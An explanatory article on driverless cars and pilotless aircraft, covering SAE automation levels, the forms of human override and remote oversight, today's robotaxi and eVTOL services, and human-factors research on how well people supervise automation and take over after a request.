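# Vehicles and aircraft without human controls: design, human factors and regulation

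## What a human override is and which vehicles lack one

Vehicles without human controls are cars, aircraft and trains that nobody aboard can steer, brake or fly, because the manufacturer has left out the steering wheel and pedals or the cockpit, or the operator keeps the controls locked away. Trains came first, and metro lines have carried passengers with no staff aboard since the 1980s. Road vehicles of this kind are new. Zoox, which Amazon owns, has run robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) without a steering wheel in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla followed in September 2026 with a two-seater, the Cybercab. In China, EHang flies passengers in a small electric aircraft with no pilot.

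A human override is any means by which a person can overrule the automation while it is operating. A human fallback is a person who is expected to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. People often conflate the two when they describe such vehicles as having "no human override". A car may have an override and no fallback if its steering wheel works but its engineers assumed that nobody would use it. Conversely, a car with no steering wheel can rely on a remote operator as its fallback.

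### Who must respond when something goes wrong

Engineers classify automated road vehicles using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and reacting to them. The task does not include choosing the destination. The easiest way to learn the levels is to ask who has to act at each one when something fails.

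At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the human override is the driver. Level 0 has no sustained automation, though the car may brake by itself in an emergency. At Level 1 a system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must still watch the road and take over at once whenever the system gets something wrong, with or without a warning. Both levels are driver assistance in the broad sense, though SAE uses that name only for Level 1 and calls the two together "driver support". The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". By that test, a person using the software that Tesla sells to owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still driving. The software can largely drive the car to a destination, but the person in the seat must be ready to intervene, as Ewing (2026) notes in *Tesla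 begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel*.

A car at Level 3 or above has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a person supervising. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

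A Level 3 system still has a human fallback. The person in the seat may stop watching the road but must remain what SAE calls receptive, in the way that people notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it. When the system encounters a failure or nears the edge of its domain, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then drives or brings the car to a halt. Some failures come with no request. If a tyre bursts, for example, SAE expects the person to feel the car pull to one side and respond.

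At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback, so everyone aboard is a passenger. When the system cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. That may mean parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, driving back to the depot, or stopping in the lane, depending on what has failed and where. A Level 5 system does the same but is not limited to a design domain, so it can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

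Depending on which of the six levels applies, a vehicle therefore relies on the driver, a person on call, or the machine. A manufacturer can justify leaving out the wheel and pedals only when the vehicle relies on the machine, with one exception that SAE added in 2021. A vehicle with no usable controls may count as Level 3 if a person elsewhere is ready to drive it over a wireless link and can perceive both its failures and its requests to intervene. A vehicle without a steering wheel may therefore still rely on a human.

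The manufacturer assigns a level according to the role that the design gives to each party, not how well the system works. SAE International states that the information needed to classify a feature "cannot be empirically derived". Somebody could watch a car complete a thousand trips without learning whether its designers had relied on a person to intervene. A Level 3 system that parks itself whenever it finds an empty shoulder is still Level 3, because it cannot reliably do so everywhere in its domain. A regulator who reads "Level 4" on an application knows whom the design relies on, but has yet to see evidence that this reliance is justified.

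### Five forms of intervention

The most familiar override is for someone in the driver's seat to take over the driving. A Waymo robotaxi is an ordinary car that the company has fitted with sensors and computers, so it still has a wheel and pedals. SAE calls a vehicle "dual-mode" if either a human or the automated system can drive it for a whole trip. On a normal ride, though, the driver's seat is empty, so nobody is there to use the controls to prevent a crash. They are more useful to an employee who comes to collect a stranded car. Even when someone is in the seat, a Level 4 system may delay handing over control, and its designers may rule out human takeover altogether if they judge that it would cause more crashes than it prevented.

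A stop button only lets a person end the trip, not control where the car goes next. Its role depends on who is watching the road. SAE International describes a Level 2 parking feature that works only while the owner, standing outside, holds down a button on the key. If a dog runs into the car's path, the owner lets go and the car stops. SAE considers the owner a driver because the feature depends on a human to see the dog. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to watch the road. When the passenger requests a stop, the ADS starts its own stopping routine and determines when and where to stop. A button that works through the ADS is therefore useful when a passenger is frightened or sick, but works poorly as a safeguard against a faulty ADS.

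Remote assistance is advice or permission from a person elsewhere while the vehicle still does its own driving. In one example from SAE, a car stops in front of an object that looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks, and the car follows it. The software does all the steering and braking in both cases, but the human judgement still matters for safety, because an assistant who mistook a solid object for an empty bag would send the car into it.

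Remote driving gives a person outside the vehicle direct control of steering, braking or acceleration, and authority to overrule the ADS. A remote driver needs a live picture and a fast, dependable connection for as long as the vehicle is moving, whereas a remote assistant can usually take time to answer while the car waits. Public accounts often do not distinguish the two roles. Ewing reports that workers in a command centre oversee the cars of Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and other operators and "can intervene if the software makes a mistake". This could describe either a remote assistant or a remote driver, so anyone assessing such a vehicle has to find out which is meant.

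The last form of override applies to every vehicle in a fleet at once. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended its freeway trips everywhere until it had resolved the safety issues, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such an order comes too late to help a car that is already in trouble, but it can address a fault in the shared software, which a person sitting in one car could neither recognize as a pattern nor correct in the others. Any company that dispatches its own fleet can also stop dispatching it. Halting vehicles that are already moving is a different and riskier power, because a robotaxi that stops on a freeway becomes an obstacle.

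### Today's vehicles compared

The table compares six vehicles on these five forms of override and gives their status in late November 2026. SAE's levels do not cover rail or aircraft, so the columns apply to the last three rows only by analogy. For the three cars, the entries on stopping from aboard are based on SAE's description of what a Level 4 passenger may request, not on an inspection of each cabin.

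| Vehicle | Driving from the seat | Stopping from aboard | Remote advice | Remote driving | Fleet-wide order | Service status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car, driver's seat empty | Controls work, nobody at them | On request | Staff can intervene, form unspecified | Unconfirmed | Yes, used in November 2026 | Paid rides in US cities; freeway trips suspended |
| Zoox robotaxi | No | On request | Staff can intervene, form unspecified | Unconfirmed | Operator can withdraw cars | Public rides in Las Vegas (paid) and San Francisco |
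| Tesla Cybercab | No permanent controls | On request | Staff can intervene, form unspecified | Unconfirmed | Operator can withdraw cars | Public rides in Austin and Dallas |
| EHang EH216-S | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Operator can ground aircraft | Certified in China; trial service in Hefei |
| Wisk Generation 6 | No | Unconfirmed | Supervisor on the ground | Unconfirmed | No fleet in service yet | Flight tests; no passenger service |
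| Unattended metro train | Often a locked console for staff | Alarm or handle; the train may run on to the next station | Control room | Varies by line | Control room can hold all trains | Regular public service |

The rows of the table show that "no override" is a matter of degree. The Zoox car and the Cybercab lack the first form of override but have at least some of the others. A passenger in the back of a Waymo car is in nearly the same position as a passenger in a Zoox, although only the Waymo has a steering wheel. Driverless metro trains often keep a driving console under a cover so that an employee can board a stalled train and move it by hand, even though people tend to think of these trains as the purest case of automation. An unattended train with a console is still Grade 4, the highest of the railway grades of automation, because the service needs no staff on board.

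Waymo is by far the largest of the road operators, with 4,000 cars giving paid rides in 14 US cities by early September 2026, by Ewing's count. Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times. It began charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026 and put its cars on Uber there on 16 November, according to Infobae's *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra* (2026). So far it carries only employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica and, as CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reports, in Atlanta. Its commercial service depends on a federal exemption from parts of eight US vehicle safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out in its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*.

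Tesla instead certified the Cybercab itself as meeting the standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on the day the service began. NHTSA's audit document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", which leaves room for a device that staff could plug in to move a car around a depot. SAE also expects that people may temporarily drive vehicles designed for driverless trips, in a yard or after a failure. The enthusiast site Teslarati, in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), gives 19 November as the start date in Dallas and reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first cars to private customers in December. Private ownership would change the Cybercab's entry under "Fleet-wide order", because a household has no control centre and no fleet to withdraw.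 Ewing thought in September that private citizens would find the car difficult or impossible to operate legally in the United States.

It is less clear whether the EH216-S is in commercial service. In *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026), an EHang executive reports more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei and describes them as groundwork for future commercial operations. (An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically.) The operator there has held a certificate for pilotless passenger flights since 2025. A Chinese video report from the same month, by Yang (2026), *好评中国｜解锁 “空中的士”*, likewise calls the service a trial. But according to the headline of Moran (2026), *The flying taxi has been "five years away" for most of our lives*, sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were on sale in two Chinese cities by July. Both accounts may be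 true if the trial sells tickets. "Trial service" is the safer description because it comes from the later reports and from people closer to the operation.

Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports that the aircraft has made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, but does not separate those that carried people. Africanews' *Japan: Autonomous air taxi completes passenger flight without a pilot* (2026) reports that at a November demonstration in Japan, one passenger flew 380 metres along a runway, while the longer flight of 1,800 metres over a river had nobody on board.

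Wisk, which Boeing owns, is the furthest from service. Wisk (2025) announced the first hover of its Generation 6 aircraft on 16 December 2025 and said that certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration was under way. In its design, the responsible human is a "Multi-Vehicle Supervisor" on the ground. In July 2026 Wisk and NASA published a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft on routes around San Francisco Bay (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). The company has since opened a landing site at Hollister, California, to test the aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*).

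### The decisions, in order

Designers who want to leave out the controls, and regulators who must approve or reject the design, face a series of decisions, each of which limits the options for the next.

1. How much would a human fallback really contribute? A person helps only by noticing the failure and then regaining control in time. If that seldom happens, leaving out the wheel costs little safety.
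2. Which controls should stay aboard? Passengers may need a way to stop the vehicle or speak to someone even if none of them could drive it, and any control that helps in one emergency can do harm when someone uses it at the wrong moment.
3. What will the vehicle do by itself when it fails? A car can usually stop within seconds. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so its automatic fallback must go on working for much longer.
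4. What may remote staff do, how many vehicles can one of them look after, and what happens when the connection drops?
5. Under which rules can anyone approve the vehicle? Many existing requirements assume a driver's seat or a cockpit with somebody in it.
6. What record in service would justify adding vehicles and places, and what record would justify taking them away again?

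## Estimating how well a person would watch the automation

A person aboard can prevent a crash only after noticing that the automation has gone wrong, so estimating how much a human fallback would help starts with how well people watch it. With driver assistance, watching is most of the driver's remaining work. A person using a Level 3 system needs to watch less because they wait for a takeover request, but some failures occur without one.

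### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic case against relying on a human watcher. Its author, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She pointed out that engineers automated these plants because they thought the operators unreliable, then counted on the same operators to rescue the plant when the automation failed. Her argument that this would work badly rests on five premises.

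1. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the automation and take over in abnormal conditions.
2. Nobody can keep watching effectively for something that almost never happens.
3. People stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time.
4. A person who is not controlling the process has a poor picture of its current state and needs time to build a better one.
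5. Skills fade without use, yet a takeover calls for more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

If all five hold, the person backing up a more reliable system will be less capable of taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also objected that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, and from more information, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This objection applies with some force to driving software. A driver cannot see how the software has classified a pedestrian, only that the car has not slowed down yet, and must decide whether it is about to.

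Better automation may make a car safer overall even if it makes the driver a worse supervisor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, and the driver, now bored, catches only 50%. One failure now gets through every 20,000 hours, so the car is twice as safe. But an assessor cannot apply a catch rate measured with an early, less reliable system to an improved one, because it would give the driver too much credit.

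Her first premise describes a design choice, and every Level 2 car on sale is an example of it. The other four are claims about people, which researchers can test.

### Watching for rare events

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean the readiness to notice something and respond to it. Norman Mackworth began to measure it in the 1940s, to find out how long a shift an airborne radar operator could usefully work. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved in regular jumps and reported the occasional larger jump. Only a little over half a percent of the jumps were larger, according to PsyToolkit, a website that offers a version of the test. Sessions lasted two hours. After the first 30 minutes, participants detected about 10% fewer of the larger jumps, and their accuracy then fell more slowly.

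Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work when she stated that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. His results support a weaker claim, because his observers quickly got worse at noticing things but did not stop noticing them. A supervisor who performed as they did would still be useful.

A road offers drivers far more to look at than the pointer in the clock test, which should help them stay alert. But serious mistakes by a good driving system may be weeks or months apart, which should make staying alert harder, and no laboratory session can reproduce such long gaps. Mackworth's observers also had no reason to think that something else was watching the clock for them, whereas drivers using automation know that the system is monitoring the road.

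### Trusting a system that usually works

Automation complacency is the habit of checking a reliable system too little. Surveys suggest it is common among owners of cars with driver assistance. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported a survey of regular users of three such systems, all of which required constant supervision. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The wide spread between brands suggests that complacency depends on more than human nature, although the three makes may also attract different sorts of buyers.

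In 2012 Google lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to employees outside the project that later became Waymo. By the company's account, the employees had promised to watch the road and knew that cameras in the cars were filming them. Some soon stopped paying attention, and one turned round at freeway speed to search the back seat for a way to charge a phone. Google concluded that it could not rely on a person to take over from a system that seemed to work, so it dropped the freeway product and set out to build a car that needed no driver. The prototype it showed in 2014 had no steering wheel or pedals. The account of this decision is Google's own and no published data support it, but this is the most direct case of a developer removing the controls because people supervised the automation poorly.

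Larger studies show less dramatic results. The most complete, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), is a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compares Level 2 driving with manual driving. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The standardized difference was 0.51, where 0.5 counts as medium, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had inflated it by favouring positive results. Glances at the instrument panel did not account for all of the difference, since drivers also looked more at things outside the car that were unrelated to driving.

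They were also somewhat more likely to take up another task, such as texting, but that result came almost entirely from three groups of drivers in simulators (a standardized difference of 0.76). In the seven groups who drove on real roads, the difference was 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. Mental workload was about the same with and without the automation. These results suggest that drivers on real roads looked away more when using the automation but, on average, did not stop supervising it.

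An average over many short drives can hide how people's behavior changes as they get used to a car. In a 2021 trial by Reagan and colleagues, ten people drove a Volvo for four weeks. They did not become more likely to do things that took their eyes and hands off driving until the second part of the trial. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a later four-week trial in which one group was more distracted as soon as it began using the system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the technology and others did so from the start.

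In AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, however, drivers appeared to be working harder under Level 2 automation, which the foundation took as a hint that they may attend to the road more closely than when driving manually. The study used the detection response task, in which drivers react to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. Researchers usually take slow reactions to mean that driving is using up the person's attention. But Vasta and Biondi caution that slow reactions can also come from having too little to do, so a sleepy driver may get the same score as a busy one. Tracking where people look measures attention more directly, and the results support Bainbridge's view.

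### Seeing the hazard and still crashing

Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 106 drivers took part in three experiments with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes of uneventful driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not deal with the object, so the driver had to. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and drivers who looked away got reminders. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object.

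Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not grasp that they had to act, apparently because half an hour of good performance had led them to expect that the car would. Bainbridge treats a failure to watch and a failure to check as nearly the same thing, but these drivers watched without checking, and a camera aimed at their faces would have shown all 21 as attentive.

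An assessor could almost use this result as an estimate. Supervision worked in 72% of cases, though with only 76 drivers the true share could plausibly be between about 61% and 81%. The drivers had only half an hour to come to trust the automation, so owners with months of good experience may do worse. On the other hand, people on a test track may assume they will be kept from harm, and may be slower to brake there than on a public road.

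The crashes were partly predictable. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) reanalysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. The aim was to develop an algorithm to identify drivers likely to crash, which would be more useful than monitoring where they look.

### Losing the picture, and then the skill

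Bainbridge observed that operators about to take manual control of a plant might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Later researchers call knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next "situation awareness", and describe a person who lacks it as "out of the loop".

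In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the idea by automating a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts) and then having it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The researchers thought the loss was probably caused by the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

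In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people a fast-changing control task at various levels of automation. This time, situation awareness tended to rise with more automation, and people's recovery after a failure showed no steady trend.

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in 2014. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how well that order matched the order of people's results, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). More automation went with better performance while the system worked (+0.51) and with worse performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though only five of the 11 experiments that measured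 it found a loss.

The pattern was much stronger in experiments where the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In those experiments, the figure for performance after a failure was −0.90. Driver assistance constantly chooses actions, so the finding would matter a great deal for cars if it were reliable. However, it comes from only six of the 18 experiments, and some of those six did not measure recovery. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students.

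Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experiments like these to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones. That is a good reason not to use −0.34 in a safety case as an estimate for motorway driving, although the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

Skill is the part of the argument with the least evidence from cars. Bainbridge drew on comparisons of plant operators, in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshot the target. She argued that a former expert who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again. Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show skills fading over years, and most people who use driver assistance still drive by hand every week.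 The concern is stronger for airline crews and for any future owner whose car does nearly all the driving. Bainbridge also noted that supervisors in her day had learned by doing the job manually, and she doubted that their successors would have the same skills.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

Trained employees may not watch the automation any better than car owners do. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car had an automated driving system under development, and a safety operator sat at the wheel to intervene if it went wrong. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

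The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings.

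The operator's conduct was extreme, and one crash can't show how often other operators looked away. But the NTSB did not treat it only as a personal failing. An employer that asks one person to sit through many nights of mostly uneventful driving creates the conditions Mackworth studied, and can expect lapses unless someone checks on that person while the car is moving.

### Monitoring, reminders and training

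Manufacturers and safety researchers respond that the car can detect when drivers stop watching and tell them to start again. Driver monitoring systems track the driver's eyes and head with a camera, or detect hands on the wheel with sensors, and issue a reminder when the driver seems inattentive.

Reminders improved visible attention in the test-track study, keeping drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel. Field results are less encouraging because people learn what the device measures. According to IIHS, many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly mastered the interval between its reminders. The institute's president likened this to training people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds. Bainbridge had described a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, though people can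 write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The reply also assumes that cars monitor drivers well, but many have done so poorly, though better equipment could correct that. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reported that many vehicles did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control, and that many gave reminders too late or too gently.

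There is much less evidence on whether reminders prevent crashes. In the test-track study, 28% of drivers crashed despite reminders and instructions, but that figure does not show how many would have crashed without them. The field trials measured glances and side tasks. A manufacturer that shows its reminders keep drivers' eyes on the road has therefore not yet shown that they prevent collisions.

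The evidence on training is also incomplete. The 21 drivers who crashed had been told about the system's limits in advance. Practice may help more than explanation. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or simulator sessions where that was impractical, and said that training should teach general strategies, since people cannot rehearse unforeseen faults. Vasta and Biondi excluded training studies because training can change drivers' behaviour considerably, so their averages describe people without it. None of the 18 experiments pooled by Onnasch and colleagues included experience of a failure in participants' training. Someone who has once felt the car fail to brake might well react faster the next time, but a company can arrange that experience far more easily for its test operators than for everyone who buys a car.

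Designers can also give the driver more to do. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others stop steering as soon as the driver touches the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of both kinds and reaches only the tentative conclusion stated in its title. Shared steering is consistent with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people stay more aware when they keep some control. It does not help in a vehicle designed without a steering wheel.

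The alternative is for the system to detect the failure and ask the person to take over. In related experiments, drivers did not have to supervise the automated driving, and the system issued a takeover request before they met the same kind of obstacle. None of them crashed. This suggests that a clear request works better than continuous watching, provided the automation can detect its own failure early enough to make one. But Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

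## Estimating whether a person could take over in time

After a takeover request, the person in the seat has to go from whatever they were doing to driving competently before the system reaches the limit of its abilities. Researchers call the seconds available for this the time budget.

### From the alarm to steady driving

Imagine a driver who is reading on a tablet at 100 km/h when a tone sounds. To take over, she must:

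1. notice the tone and realize what it means;
2. look up at the road;
3. put down the tablet and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals;
4. work out what is happening, including what is beside and behind her;
5. decide whether to brake, steer or do neither;
6. carry out the manoeuvre and bring the car back to a steady course.

The stages overlap. A driver can reach for the steering wheel out of habit, without knowing anything about the traffic, so her hands may be ready well before she understands the scene. A sensor that records her first touch on the wheel shows that she has finished the third stage, but it gives no information about the next three.

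Most experiments use a slightly later marker. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the interval between the request, or the hazard if there is no request, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Even this interval can end too early, because a startled driver may brake before looking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, since its quality also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation.

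### Five or seven seconds before a crash

In the 2013 simulator experiment *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how drivers respond when they have very little time to take over. They told 32 BMW employees that the automation was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual search task on a screen while the car drove at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash in the lane. At that moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the crash. The driver could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A comparison group of 17 met the same crash while driving manually, with no warning.

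The analysis covers 28 of the drivers with automation. Those given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. Those given 7 seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65, so they spent part of the extra time deciding what to do. Attentive manual drivers reacted in roughly half the time.

In both groups the average driver could have stopped. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 m each second, so a driver who braked after 2.06 seconds was still 98 m from the wreck. Stopping in that distance takes steady braking of about 5.7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. However, in the 7-second group, a driver who relied on steering and was two standard deviations slower than average would have begun to turn 6.3 seconds after the request, 23 m from the wreck. If the times followed a normal distribution, about one driver in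 forty would be slower still. A safety case depends on these slowest drivers, and a sample of thirteen is too small to measure how slow they are.

The manoeuvres were also poor. In the 5-second group, some drivers made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Accelerations, which show how close the tyres came to losing their grip, averaged 6.8 m/s² against 2.9 for manual drivers with the same warning distance. With 7 seconds the figures were 5.7 and 1.8, so two more seconds did not make up for having been out of the loop. Most of the drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway some of these apparently successful takeovers could have ended in a second collision.

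### Forty seconds to settle

The last stage, steadying the car, takes far longer than the first response. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues asked experienced drivers to use automation at 70 mph on a simulated motorway and recorded the first minute after it switched off. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds.

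For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They then made a burst of exaggerated ones, and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues attribute the better performance in the other drive to its predictable switch-off timing. Whether inattention or unpredictable timing explains the difference, the result is a problem for designers, because a real takeover request often reaches someone who is both inattentive and not expecting it.

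The 40 seconds are how long drivers took to drive as steadily as they did a little later. Avoiding an obstacle takes less time, as Gold's drivers could brake or swerve within four seconds. No group in the study drove manually throughout, so the results do not show how much of the early wandering was dangerous. The sample size is also slightly uncertain, because the paper reports results for 37 drivers, although 46 participants less the 12 with missing data would leave 34. Still, if a car hands over control shortly before a sharp bend or a busy junction, the driver has to handle it when least able to drive well.

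### When nobody is in a hurry

Many takeovers can be planned. A system approved only for motorways, for example, must hand back control before the exit and can give plenty of notice. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a study of such handovers with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. With no hazard ahead, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers who were also doing another task were slower on average, and their times varied more.

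The driver with the slowest time, 25.7 seconds, may not have needed that long. A driver who can see that the road is clear may finish reading a paragraph before taking over, and would probably move faster if a lorry were in the way. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, estimates that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when there is no time pressure, depending on what they are doing. But a system that relies on a prompt response will treat a driver who is still reading the same as one who is unable to take over.

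The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports Stanton's view that the challenge for designers is to accommodate the full range of response times instead of working to the mean or median. He and Eriksson also warned against using data from critical situations to set the time for routine handovers. People respond faster in critical situations, so a time limit based on those responses would rush people in routine handovers into taking over before they were ready.

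### What makes people slower

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 average take-over times, one for each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At the slow end, drivers were responding to a 60-second countdown.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds around the 2.72-second mean describes how much the average times differed between conditions, and individual drivers varied more. Conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the average driver is likely to lengthen the tail of the distribution as well. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that single drivers could have taken much longer than any of the means and that collisions are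 outliers in the distribution. An assessment based on the average alone therefore leaves out the drivers who crash.

The table gives the changes in mean take-over time that Zhang and colleagues found when a single experiment compared two conditions. The last column converts them into distance travelled at 100 km/h.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
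| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s | +38 m |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s | +37 m |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | +8 m |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s | +33 m |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s | +14 m |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s | −39 m |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s | −15 m |
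| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −28 m |

*From five or fewer studies.

Holding a device delays a takeover much more than looking at a fixed screen does, presumably because the driver has to put the device down first. A manufacturer can therefore cut most of a second from the takeover time by showing films on the dashboard. The system can also switch off a dashboard screen, which it cannot do with a handheld phone.

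The figure for closed eyes is a poor guide to how quickly a sleeper would respond. A participant who shuts their eyes on instruction is awake and waiting for a signal, whereas a sleeper has to wake up first. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their comparison across all the studies because too few studies had recorded it. An assessor should treat 1.19 seconds as a lower bound for someone who has dozed off.

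Age made no consistent difference, but several of the best-known experiments tested few old drivers. Gold's participants had an average age of 28, and the oldest in Eriksson and Stanton's study was 52. The result is therefore weak evidence about 80-year-old drivers, who might have the most to gain from automation.

### What a simulator leaves out

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports the same average and range as Zhang and colleagues and cautions that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. More realistic equipment does not seem to change the times much. They averaged 2.67 seconds in basic simulators, 2.84 in mid-range ones and 2.57 in the group that combined moving simulators with real cars.

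The larger problem is that participants expect the alarm, because they have signed up for a study of automated driving and practised responding to it. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. An owner might go weeks without one and forget what the tone means. In the table, a second takeover was one second faster than the first, and anticipating the request saved half a second, which suggests the size of the error. Both figures come from people who were already in an experiment, so the difference between participants and owners could well be larger.

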